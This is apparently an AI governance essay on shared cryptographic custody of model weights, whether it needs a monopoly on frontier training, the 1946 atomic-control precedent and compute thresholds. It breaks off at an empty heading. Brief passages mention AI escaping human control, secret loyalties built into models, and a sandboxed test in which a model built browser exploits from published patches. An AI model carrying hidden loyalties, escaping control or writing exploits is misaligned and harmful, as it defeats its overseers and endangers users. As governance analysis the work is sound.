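# Extending shared custody of an AI model to the training of its successors

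## What shared custody of a model means, and how fast the held model falls behind

Under shared custody of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, several parties, usually states, must agree before any of them can use, move or release the model. No such arrangement exists yet. People propose it because they worry about both ordinary ways of holding a very capable model. A company or government that keeps the model to itself gains whatever power comes with it, and everyone else has to trust that holder. A company that publishes the model gives up control of it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of published models, stresses that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can cheaply train its safeguards away. Licence terms offer little protection. The Chinese military allegedly used a Meta model whose licence prohibited this. Under shared custody,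 the model would stay secret and usable, and no single state could turn it to its own purposes.

Shared custody of a model means shared custody of a file containing its weights. A model turns input into output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At a byte or two each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers set the weights in a training run, a computation on large numbers of chips that adjusts them automatically until the model handles its training data well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computers can run or alter the model without repeating the training.

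Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A model's FLOP count is an unreliable guide to its capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took little more than a quarter as many FLOP as GPT-4 and far outscores it. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given time, and a frontier model is one at or near it.

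### Splitting the key

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) describes a custody mechanism for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The draft treaty names nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

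MacAskill worries that a US government might take control of all the machines once the project had built AGI, since half of its data centres would be on American soil. If the weights were encrypted, the government could not read them even though it had seized the chips.

In practice the procedure could run like this:

1. A training run ends, and the weights lie in readable form on the machines that produced them. The project encrypts the file with one long random key.
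2. The project splits the key into nine parts and hands one to each founder. It then destroys the whole key and every readable copy of the weights.
3. When the founders want to use the model, at least six of them send their parts to a machine that they all trust. The machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.
4. When the agreed use ends, the machine erases the key and the readable weights. The encrypted file can stay in storage anywhere.

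The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for the splitting in 1979. Treat the key as a number *s*. Pick five more numbers at random, *a₁* to *a₅*, and form the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points determine a polynomial of this degree completely, so any six founders can reconstruct f and read off the key, which is f(0). Five points reveal nothing. For every conceivable value of the key there is exactly one such polynomial through those five points, so five founders who pool their parts know no more about the key than a stranger does.

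Unlocking the model takes two thirds of the nine founders, so any six can unlock it and any four can block it by withholding their parts. The United States can do neither alone, although its 52 percent of the votes would let it decide the project's routine business. The five English-speaking founders, who already share intelligence, are one short of the number needed to unlock the weights. The other four, whom MacAskill includes because the chip industry depends on them, are just enough to block.

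The scheme is weakest at steps 2 and 3. No cryptography can prove that the project destroyed every readable copy in step 2, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Step 3 is harder still if the model answers customers all day, because it then has to sit decrypted in the memory of working machines, within reach of whoever runs the building. Chips that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor reduce this risk. MacAskill would also put kill switches on the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding states could use, but these would not stop a copy that had already been taken elsewhere.

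Encryption may also need replacing while an agreement is in force. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* in December 2026 that US security agencies and a group of large technology firms were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Shamir's splitting would remain secure against quantum computers because it does not rely on a hard mathematical problem, but the channels that carry the parts and the digital signatures that prove who sent them usually do.

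### What the developer keeps

If all of this works, the company that trained the model no longer has a readable copy, but it has lost only one file. Özcan and colleagues divide a model into training data, code and weights, and point out that outsiders who have only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Custodians would have only the weights, so they could run the model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a modest amount of new data, but they would lack the means to produce the next one.

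The developer, by contrast, still has the data and the code. It also has the records of which experiments failed, the engineers who remember why, and the chips, none of which a custody agreement about a file can cover. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, compared with about 10 percent in China. In MacAskill's coalition, the other eight founders would hold eight ninths of the key but very little of what they would need to train a replacement.

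Traces of the sealed model may also survive. During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages, and a developer that kept a late one could resume training from there. It may also have stored the model's answers and could train a new model on them. This technique, called distillation, transfers part of the old model's ability. OpenAI takes it seriously enough to have strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation in its latest models, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the company's safety documentation.

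OpenAI's releases show how little time sealing one model file would gain. If nine states had locked up GPT-6 Astra when its release began in early September 2026, its successor would still have been announced about eleven weeks later, on 17 November, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points above its predecessor on the benchmarking firm's composite test. The interval is so short that work on the successor very likely began before the first customers saw GPT-6 Astra. Custody of the older file would have given none of the nine states a say in that work.

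Sealing a model disadvantages its developer when the model is itself a research tool. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it has released to outside customers. Without such a model, OpenAI's engineers would presumably work more slowly, though they would still have the previous one.

This limits what the split key can do against the defection that MacAskill fears. A government that seized the data centres would also find the code on the disks and the engineers nearby. The encrypted weights would delay it only until it trained an equivalent model. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project's members also agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

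### How fast a held model ages

Epoch AI combines the results of many separate tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among older models that don't reason at length before answering, and by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that do. At the faster rate, a sealed model falls behind the frontier by a little over one point a month.

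For example, GPT-5 was the best model in the world on the day of its release. If a group of states had put it in shared custody that day, later models would have overtaken it.

| Release | Model | Score | Points above GPT-5 | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153 | 3 | 3 |
| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open-weight) | 151 | 1 | 8 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162 | 12 | 10 |
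| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166–169 | 16–19 | 13 |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 174 | 24 | 15 |

The differences between older models show how large these gaps are. GPT-4 scores 126 and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, scores about 143. By September 2026, GPT-5 trailed the frontier by roughly the difference between those two scores. The industry had taken 21 months to get from GPT-4 to o1, and it took 13 months to move that far past GPT-5. By November the gap had grown to 24 points, the same as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The industry took 29 months to gain 24 points the first time and 15 months the second.

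The last row may exaggerate the pace. A steady 14 points a year would have put the frontier 17 to 18 points above GPT-5 in November, and Bogaart and colleagues say that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend. They say AI's contributions to research may be speeding up progress, but caution that one model's score is a single data point.

Epoch also re-estimates its scores as test results come in, which is why GPT-6 Astra has a range in the table. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 166. The November newsletter puts it at 169, after a change of statistical method that moved the stronger models by about one point on average. Lee also reports that Astra led the overall index at the time but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so the date on which a model was overtaken can depend on the field. A treaty that attached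 consequences to losing first place would have to specify the index, the edition and the field.

First place among AI models now changes hands quickly. GPT-4 kept it for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch has counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The most recent model to gain and then lose first place, GPT-6 Astra, held it for about nine weeks. It reached the top in early September, was sharing the position with Claude Opus 5.5 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

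However, seven weeks is a poor measure of how soon a held model becomes useless, because some of the 17 changes were tiny. GPT-5 lost first place after two months to GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of itself, by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. It took more than three months for a rival company to pass GPT-5.

The time until anyone can download an equally good model is longer, and it matters more to custodians. In a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The two newer figures are only loosely consistent, since 8 points at the trend rate would be a lag of nearly seven months.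 GPT-5 stayed ahead of every open-weight model for about eight months, until April 2026.

Four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. Estimates for computer security, where the stakes for custody are high, are also longer. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a range of four to seven months from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Four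 to eight months seems a fair working estimate.

An index score is a poor guide to what a user would notice. Epoch's newsletter and data pages give more concrete examples. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. In ten months, they went from 28 to 80 percent on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two top scorers on the index. So a gap of 24 points, though large on tests, may be smaller in office work.

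### What an old model is still good for

A held model loses its commercial value first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol matches the old GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If a consortium had taken custody of GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to pay for its data centres by selling access, its customers could have bought the same quality elsewhere for less than a sixth of the price by the end of November. MacAskill's founders would invest in proportion to their shares and draw profits in return, so such a loss would reach their treasuries.

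The held model takes longer to lose parity with rivals, and the founders lose bargaining power as it does. Four founders who refuse to release their key parts have leverage over a fifth that needs the model, but that leverage shrinks as soon as the fifth can buy a better model or train one itself. A rival company had a slightly better model than GPT-5 after three months and a much better one within ten. A blocking vote over GPT-5 at that point would have given the states that held it very little leverage, unless they could also block its successors.

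An old model keeps its abilities, so it has some use as a fallback. A state that lost access to a foreign company's commercial services could still run a model from the year before, which may be enough for a tax office or a hospital. But the state would need its own chips, or a friendly founder's, and it would need five others to hand over their parts. Shared custody therefore protects a member much better against an outside supplier than against its fellow members.

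A held model can also still do harm after it falls behind. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, attack Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million active users. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, worked out the flaw behind each fix, and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The tests ran in an isolated environment and the same approach failed against Chrome, but GLM 5.3 belongs to a class of models that trails the frontier by half a year in this field.

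Newer models can make an older one somewhat less dangerous for computer security by finding and repairing flaws before it can exploit them. This helps less against the attack on Firefox, which was built from published repairs, so faster repairs help only if users also receive them faster. It helps even less against biological weapons, because vaccines and hospitals can't be updated like software. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for computer security and "High" for biological and chemical risks, according to the safety documentation that Mowshowitz quotes. Custodians of such a model would have to guard it long after it stopped earning money.

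How much guarding a model achieves depends on what other developers publish. If nine states had sealed GPT-5 in August 2025 and kept it perfectly secure, they would have kept its general level of ability from the public until April 2026. From then on, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher. Users can remove its safeguards, as they can with any open-weight model.

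## Whether joint custody requires a monopoly on frontier training

Splitting the key to a model among several holders does not let them stop a rival from training a better one. Several authors therefore propose that a single jointly owned institution do all frontier training worldwide. This monopoly would demand far more of states than sharing a key does. Whether they need it depends on what they want the model for, and on whether they can control later training without doing all of it themselves.

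### Four arrangements

States that share custody of a model must decide who may train its successors, meaning later models that match or exceed it. They could choose among at least four rules.

| Arrangement | The shared institution | Companies in member states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed custody | Holds one model and trains nothing | Train what they like | Train what they like |
| Deposit duty | Holds every successor that members produce, but trains nothing | Train what they like, but hand over the weights of any successor | Train what they like |
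| Competing consortium | Trains frontier models and holds them | Train what they like and keep it | Train what they like |
| Sole developer | Trains and holds all frontier models | Train only models below the frontier | Face the same ban, if the members can extend it to them |

Fixed custody costs the least but becomes outdated the soonest. Its natural extension seems to be a deposit duty, under which the custodians would encrypt the weights and split a new key each time a member's company finished a successor. But the company would have the readable weights before anyone else, through the last weeks of training and the first weeks of testing, and it would keep the data and the code afterwards. It would also have less reason to spend heavily on a model that it must give up, unless the custodians paid for the model or let the company keep selling access. The duty would bind only members, so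 a company that disliked the terms could do its next training run in a country that had not signed.

Countries could form a competing consortium without anyone's permission. In one version, which MacAskill mentions in his Forethought note, democracies other than the United States could pool their money in an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European planemaker, partly as a threat to bring Washington into a joint project. The members would have a recent model that no foreign supplier could withdraw, but no say over anyone else's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a jointly run project does not by itself remove competing companies or powerful countries' incentive to start their own projects. When the United States and its partners built a joint satellite network, the Soviet Union built a rival one with other socialist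 countries.

Only the sole-developer arrangement includes a prohibition, and that prohibition is worth little unless it reaches companies and governments that never joined.

### The argument from custody to monopoly

Supporters of a sole developer can argue as follows:

1. States take joint custody of a model so that nobody outside their arrangement holds a stronger one.
2. Anyone who is free to train at the frontier will soon hold a stronger one.
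3. Custody therefore fails unless nobody outside the arrangement is free to train at the frontier.
4. The only dependable way to ensure that is to have one developer.

A government may want custody only to guarantee its access to a capable model that no foreign company or president can switch off. The argument for a monopoly doesn't apply to that aim, because the government needs a fairly recent model but not the best one. Fixed custody would meet that need for a year or so, and a competing consortium would meet it for as long as its members kept paying, even while everyone else went on training. Guaranteed access protects a state from being cut off by a supplier, but not from a hostile neighbour that uses a newer model to break into its networks.

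Other governments may mainly fear one another. If Canada and Japan joined to stop the United States from holding the strongest model alone, they would need a rule that binds the United States. A deposit duty with good inspectors might be enough.

A monopoly on frontier training is not enough for governments that want to keep a dangerous ability out of public hands, however strictly the members enforce it. The danger begins at a fixed level of ability, and more developers reach any fixed level every year. Kimi K2.6 was well behind the frontier when it passed GPT-5, so a ban that covered only frontier runs would not have stopped its developer from training it.

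Very few developers would soon catch up if they were free to train. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. Most of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. A ban could therefore begin with a few dozen organisations under a handful of governments. The number of organisations will probably grow, as Hausenloy and colleagues expect, as chips become cheaper and investment increases.

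The last step of the argument is the weakest, because controlling all frontier training does not require limiting it to one developer. A central body could require its approval for every frontier run, place observers in the laboratories, and take custody of each finished model. Nobody could then train at the frontier without permission, but there could still be five developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) describes a similar option, in which several projects would continue but each would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI.

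So the argument shows that states that want nobody to get ahead of them must control who trains at the frontier. To justify having only one developer, its supporters must also show that control over several developers fails. The fullest attempt to show this for a dangerous technology dates from 1946.

### The atomic precedent

In January 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants how an international body might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Less than two months later, they submitted *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state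 whose committee had appointed the consultants.

The consultants first tried to make inspection work. States would keep their reactors and uranium plants, promise not to build bombs, and admit international inspectors. After studying this in detail, the consultants unanimously rejected inspection as a sole safeguard. Peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. A power reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or a bomb, so finding plutonium doesn't tell an inspector what the state intends to do with it. Each government would suspect its neighbours and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

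The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. They quoted an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few people with the necessary skill would want the job, and the consultants thought Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone.

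The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority, acting for all nations, would mine the uranium, run the production plants and do all research on explosives. Nations and companies would keep everything else, including most research and the safer kinds of reactor, under licence. The Authority would keep re-examining the boundary between the two. Inspectors would no longer have to ask about purposes, because a uranium mine opened by anyone but the Authority would itself be a violation, or, in the consultants' phrase, a "red light". The consultants still wanted inspection, but it would have far less to cover.

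Barnard and colleagues had a separate reason for wanting the Authority to do development work as well as police it. They argued that inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory if they don't know the principle it works on. They concluded that an agency limited to policing would soon fall behind the technology and would neither attract nor keep good scientists.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan on these lines to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license the rest, and lead the world in atomic knowledge. Punishment was central to his proposal. Running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States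 would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system was operating effectively.

Five days later, the Soviet Union replied with the reverse order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed outlawing atomic weapons at once and destroying existing stocks within three months of ratification. In the accompanying speech, reported in the newspaper article *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he argued that the secret of atomic energy could not remain one country's property indefinitely. The American consultants agreed, and thought the US monopoly would end in any case and international control would only speed this up. The two sides disagreed about sovereignty. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of the July debate, Gromyko held that nations should punish violators within their own borders. His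 government also insisted on keeping its veto.

In December the Commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the states never created the authority. Opponents charged that it would have been an international trust under American domination. Its failure is weaker evidence about the design than it may seem. The introduction to an online collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Under any design, they would have found it hard to accept the order of steps, because the Soviet Union would have given up the right to build a bomb while the United States still had some. A state that trails in AI today would face the same choice if it had to stop training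 before the leader put its own models and laboratories under joint control.

### What carries over to AI

States could agree on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which nobody may train without permission. Any unlicensed run above it would then be a violation whatever its purpose, whether there was one permitted developer or ten. Such a rule would work up to a point.

Inside a licensed laboratory, however, inspectors would face the plutonium problem again. They would have to check that the company was training the model it had described, that it had handed over the final weights rather than an earlier checkpoint, and that it had not hidden a second run among its experiments. The consultants expected to need 300 people per plant for this kind of work, and it is the best reason to prefer a sole developer to a licensing system.

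A sole developer would eliminate such laboratories outside the project, but someone would still have to do the training. MacAskill's project would contract it to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the same engineers would use the same kind of machines, and the founding states would still need people who could tell what those engineers were doing. A single project might reduce the companies' reasons to cheat, but the founding states would need nearly as many inspectors.

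The consultants could also rely on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled every later step. Hausenloy and colleagues want to use computing power in the same way, arguing that AI will always need it. But no physical law sets a minimum number of FLOP for a given ability, and the number that developers need keeps falling. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would lower the threshold over time.

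The 1946 argument about knowledge applies better to AI. An agency that has never trained a frontier model could easily miss a new method that gets the same result with a tenth of the chips. To stay competent, the agency has to be a developer but not the only one, since a consortium with competitors would learn just as much as a monopoly. The need for expertise therefore supports having a shared developer, but only the other 1946 argument, the need for clear danger signals, supports banning the rest.

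### A ban, a lead, or both

Of the proposals for a sole developer, MAGIC goes furthest. A single facility, among the most secure on Earth, would have the exclusive right to train advanced AI, and all the signatory states would forbid training runs above a set size everywhere else. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would continue as before. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, consider audits of finished models insufficient because a system may gain abilities quickly during training. They want overseers to be able to abort a run, and they think this requires central control of it.

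MAGIC would also deliberately work slowly. Its scientists would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes the same consortium, argues that MAGIC could work this way because a global cap on computation would free it from any race.

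Under this design, MAGIC would have no lead to fall back on. If one capable country stayed outside and kept training at the recent pace, it would soon have a stronger model than a consortium that had deliberately stopped advancing. The ban would therefore have to hold nearly everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states would have good reasons to sign, since MAGIC would share its scientific and economic benefits with every member, including those whose citizens never see its research. They explicitly set aside the ban's political feasibility. They also concede that a single centre might innovate less, and would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. In such a network, the monopoly would be over permission to train, which is close to a licensing system.

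MacAskill also wants a ban and a lead. His "Intelsat for AGI" would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project would be far enough ahead to slow down when it mattered. He thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly, in law or in practice, and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. His reasons for wanting "at least a short-term monopoly" concern the months in which AI begins to speed up its own development. A developer without close rivals could pause for a few months at a time, put helpful uses first, forbid the most dangerous ones, and secure the weights more easily.

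Under the plan, countries outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing". They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The United States would share the costs with other members, secure its chip supply, and largely control the monopoly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a bargain in which other members would have real influence over a few decisions, such as when to release a model, and Washington would decide the rest. That should make the project acceptable to the United States and spare it a good deal of bureaucracy.

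MacAskill's draft treaty, the best-known plan for a joint monopoly on frontier training, is less strict than his summary suggests. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text includes a licensing system. Members may train above the threshold if the project approves and can verify that the new model will not be able to automate a meaningful part of AI research.

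Bostrom doubts that any version of a joint project that is feasible now would be large enough to gain a commanding lead by spending alone. MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he admits that governments may find it hard to put one trillion, let alone ten, into a single project. But he argues that governments can remove obstacles that money alone can't, by guaranteeing chip orders years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules. He acknowledges that larger runs would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly accept that in exchange for more control. This is a gamble, because the project would have to speed AI up before it could slow it down, and a hostile state would see only that AI was speeding up.

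If the lead is doubtful, the monopoly depends more on the ban, which needs the consent of every country able to compete. Bostrom thinks the political will for this is very questionable. He adds that if it did appear, states might equally agree to stop their own projects in favour of a private company in which they held shares. He grants, however, that China might be willing to close its projects for an intergovernmental body but not for an American corporation.

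### Working through companies

Under Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, existing frontier developers would sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate them and make its promise not to seize them as binding as possible. In one version, several such companies compete, much as they do now. In the other, the government licenses a single privately owned company, impedes its rivals or lets it buy them, and asks other countries to ban rivals within their borders. Bostrom does not choose between the versions, so his proposal allows a monopoly but does not require one.

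He argues that courts, shareholders and governments have long experience with property rights and company law, whereas a new treaty organisation would be untested and might take years to set up. If influential people in many countries owned part of a company, they would have a motive to defend it against seizure, and rival states might have somewhat less reason to race it. He also argues that broad share ownership is less unequal than it looks. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

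The model is a weak form of custody. A shareholder can vote for board members but can't unlock or withhold the weights, and the host government could still forbid a product or shut down development. Bostrom's best reply is a proposal to give a set of countries cryptographic keys, which each would use to send periodic signed messages to the company's data centres. The machines would run only as long as enough messages arrived, so a large enough group of countries could stop them by withholding their messages.

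Unlike a split key, which protects one file, the signals control the machines, so they apply to any model that runs or trains there. The countries would therefore not have to agree on whether a new model counts as a successor. They would need the system to cover enough of the developer's computers, and they would have to trust that the developer could not quietly remove it or train elsewhere. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan have the same advantage and weakness.

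Some people object that the model would reward the founders and early investors of companies that took reckless risks, and would give them lasting influence. Taxes could reduce the windfall without ending the arrangement, and Bostrom counts on governments everywhere to tax part of the profits. He also writes that, at present, this degree of participation through shareholding is certainly not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts.

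### Power in one place

A 2024 Forethought paper considers the narrower question of whether Western countries should merge their frontier projects into one. It calls the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. The main risk it identifies is concentration of power. With several developers, outsiders who understand the technology can expose malpractice at any one of them, and competition pushes each to sell its best models widely and cheaply. A single project would not face that competition, and it would work more closely with the one government able to oversee it. A small group inside could more easily keep the strongest systems for itself, or build a secret loyalty into them that nobody outside had the skill to detect.

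They also doubt that a single merged Western project would reduce racing or improve security. It would stop Western companies from racing each other, but it could prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the weights. It could spend more on security and would leave fewer systems to protect, but it would be a more tempting target, and a big enough project might have more people and buildings to guard than several small ones. They don't expect the market to end up with a single developer anyway. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer can enter, split the revenue and still make a profit.

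MacAskill would reply that several countries would share control of his project. He expects its nine founding countries, each fearing domination by the others, to insist on checks that no single government would accept. He also thinks a group of democratic leaders is less likely to have dictatorial ambitions than any one of them alone. This is the strongest case for sharing a monopoly among states. But Forethought's researchers ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. MacAskill's keys and kill switches are a partial answer at best, since the United States would still have half of the data centres and, very likely, most of the engineers. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main hesitations.

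How people weigh this trade-off depends heavily on how likely they think it is that an AI system will escape human control. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, and say a much higher figure could reverse their conclusion. Someone who puts it at 50 percent would probably accept more concentrated power in return for fewer competitors.

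The paper's most useful contribution may be its intermediate designs. In one, a central project does only the expensive general training and the safety tests, then shares models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which adapt them and compete to sell them. The project would control the frontier but be barred from the profitable business built on it. In another, several developers remain, and the leader has to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one, so that nobody could get very far ahead. A custodian could also apply that rule by releasing the held model, although custody would then no longer serve to keep the model secret. These schemes would need tight supervision, and the paper does not claim that anyone has yet found a design strong enough.

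### Whether a joint project is any safer

Some supporters of a cap on computation reject MAGIC for a different reason. The cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and a system that escapes control is dangerous whether a company or a consortium built it. If states set the cap low enough to be sure that nothing beneath it is dangerous, many of them will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and an exemption for one institution will look unfair. If they set it so high that models near it may be dangerous, the exempt institution is in danger too. On this view, only a rule without exceptions will both win acceptance and protect people.

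Shared custody does not protect against this danger, because a split key controls only who may switch the model on, and the danger comes from the model once it is running.

The best reply is that a monopoly would reduce the number of risky training attempts and could slow them down. Suppose, for illustration, that each time a developer trains a new generation of model, there is an independent 1 percent chance of disaster. If five competing developers each train four generations, they make 20 attempts, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If a single developer trains four generations, the chance is about 4 percent. That developer could also take longer over each generation, which might reduce the 1 percent.

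The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If they all use the same methods and would make the same mistake, the first disaster is almost as likely with one of them training as with five, and most of the benefit disappears. The remaining benefit is the time to look for the mistake before going on. MAGIC is designed to take that time, and its founding rule would be to stop when a safety proof fails.

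MacAskill's project would have the option to pause but might not use it. Its backers would have paid for much larger training runs to get ahead, and the runner-up would probably be China. Forethought's researchers warn that if governments centralise development to beat China, leaders may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than they would otherwise have had.

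## Deciding which training runs count as successors

Whether custodians want to ban later training, license it or collect its results, they need a rule about which training runs count. Comparing each new model with the held one after training may come too late. Barnett (2026) explains why in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it, and a state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Custodians therefore need a trigger, a fact they can establish before or during training that brings a run under their rules. The trigger could be the size of the run, the capability the developer is aiming for, or the new model's descent from the held one.

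### A limit on size

Size is the easiest criterion to establish, because developers have to secure the chips before they start. MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published in January 2026, limits training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP. Members need the project's permission to exceed this limit, and a country outside the project keeps its benefits only if it has verifiably not tried to exceed the limit without permission.

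On published figures, MacAskill's limit did not cover any existing model when he wrote it, though it may now. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the limit. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would go from half the limit to the limit in five months. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, unofficially estimates one model at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and guesses that it is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model.

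Custodians could not enforce the limit from public information and would need the developers' own records. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the size of a run from the model's test scores. In tests on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its survey from around mid-2025 lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might be.

Anyone setting a computing limit would also have to decide what counts toward it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering customers. If the limit counts only the final run, a developer can run unlimited experiments to find out how to make that run smaller. If it counts the experiments too, every large laboratory will be over the limit most of the time, even when its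 work is harmless.

### How the limit erodes

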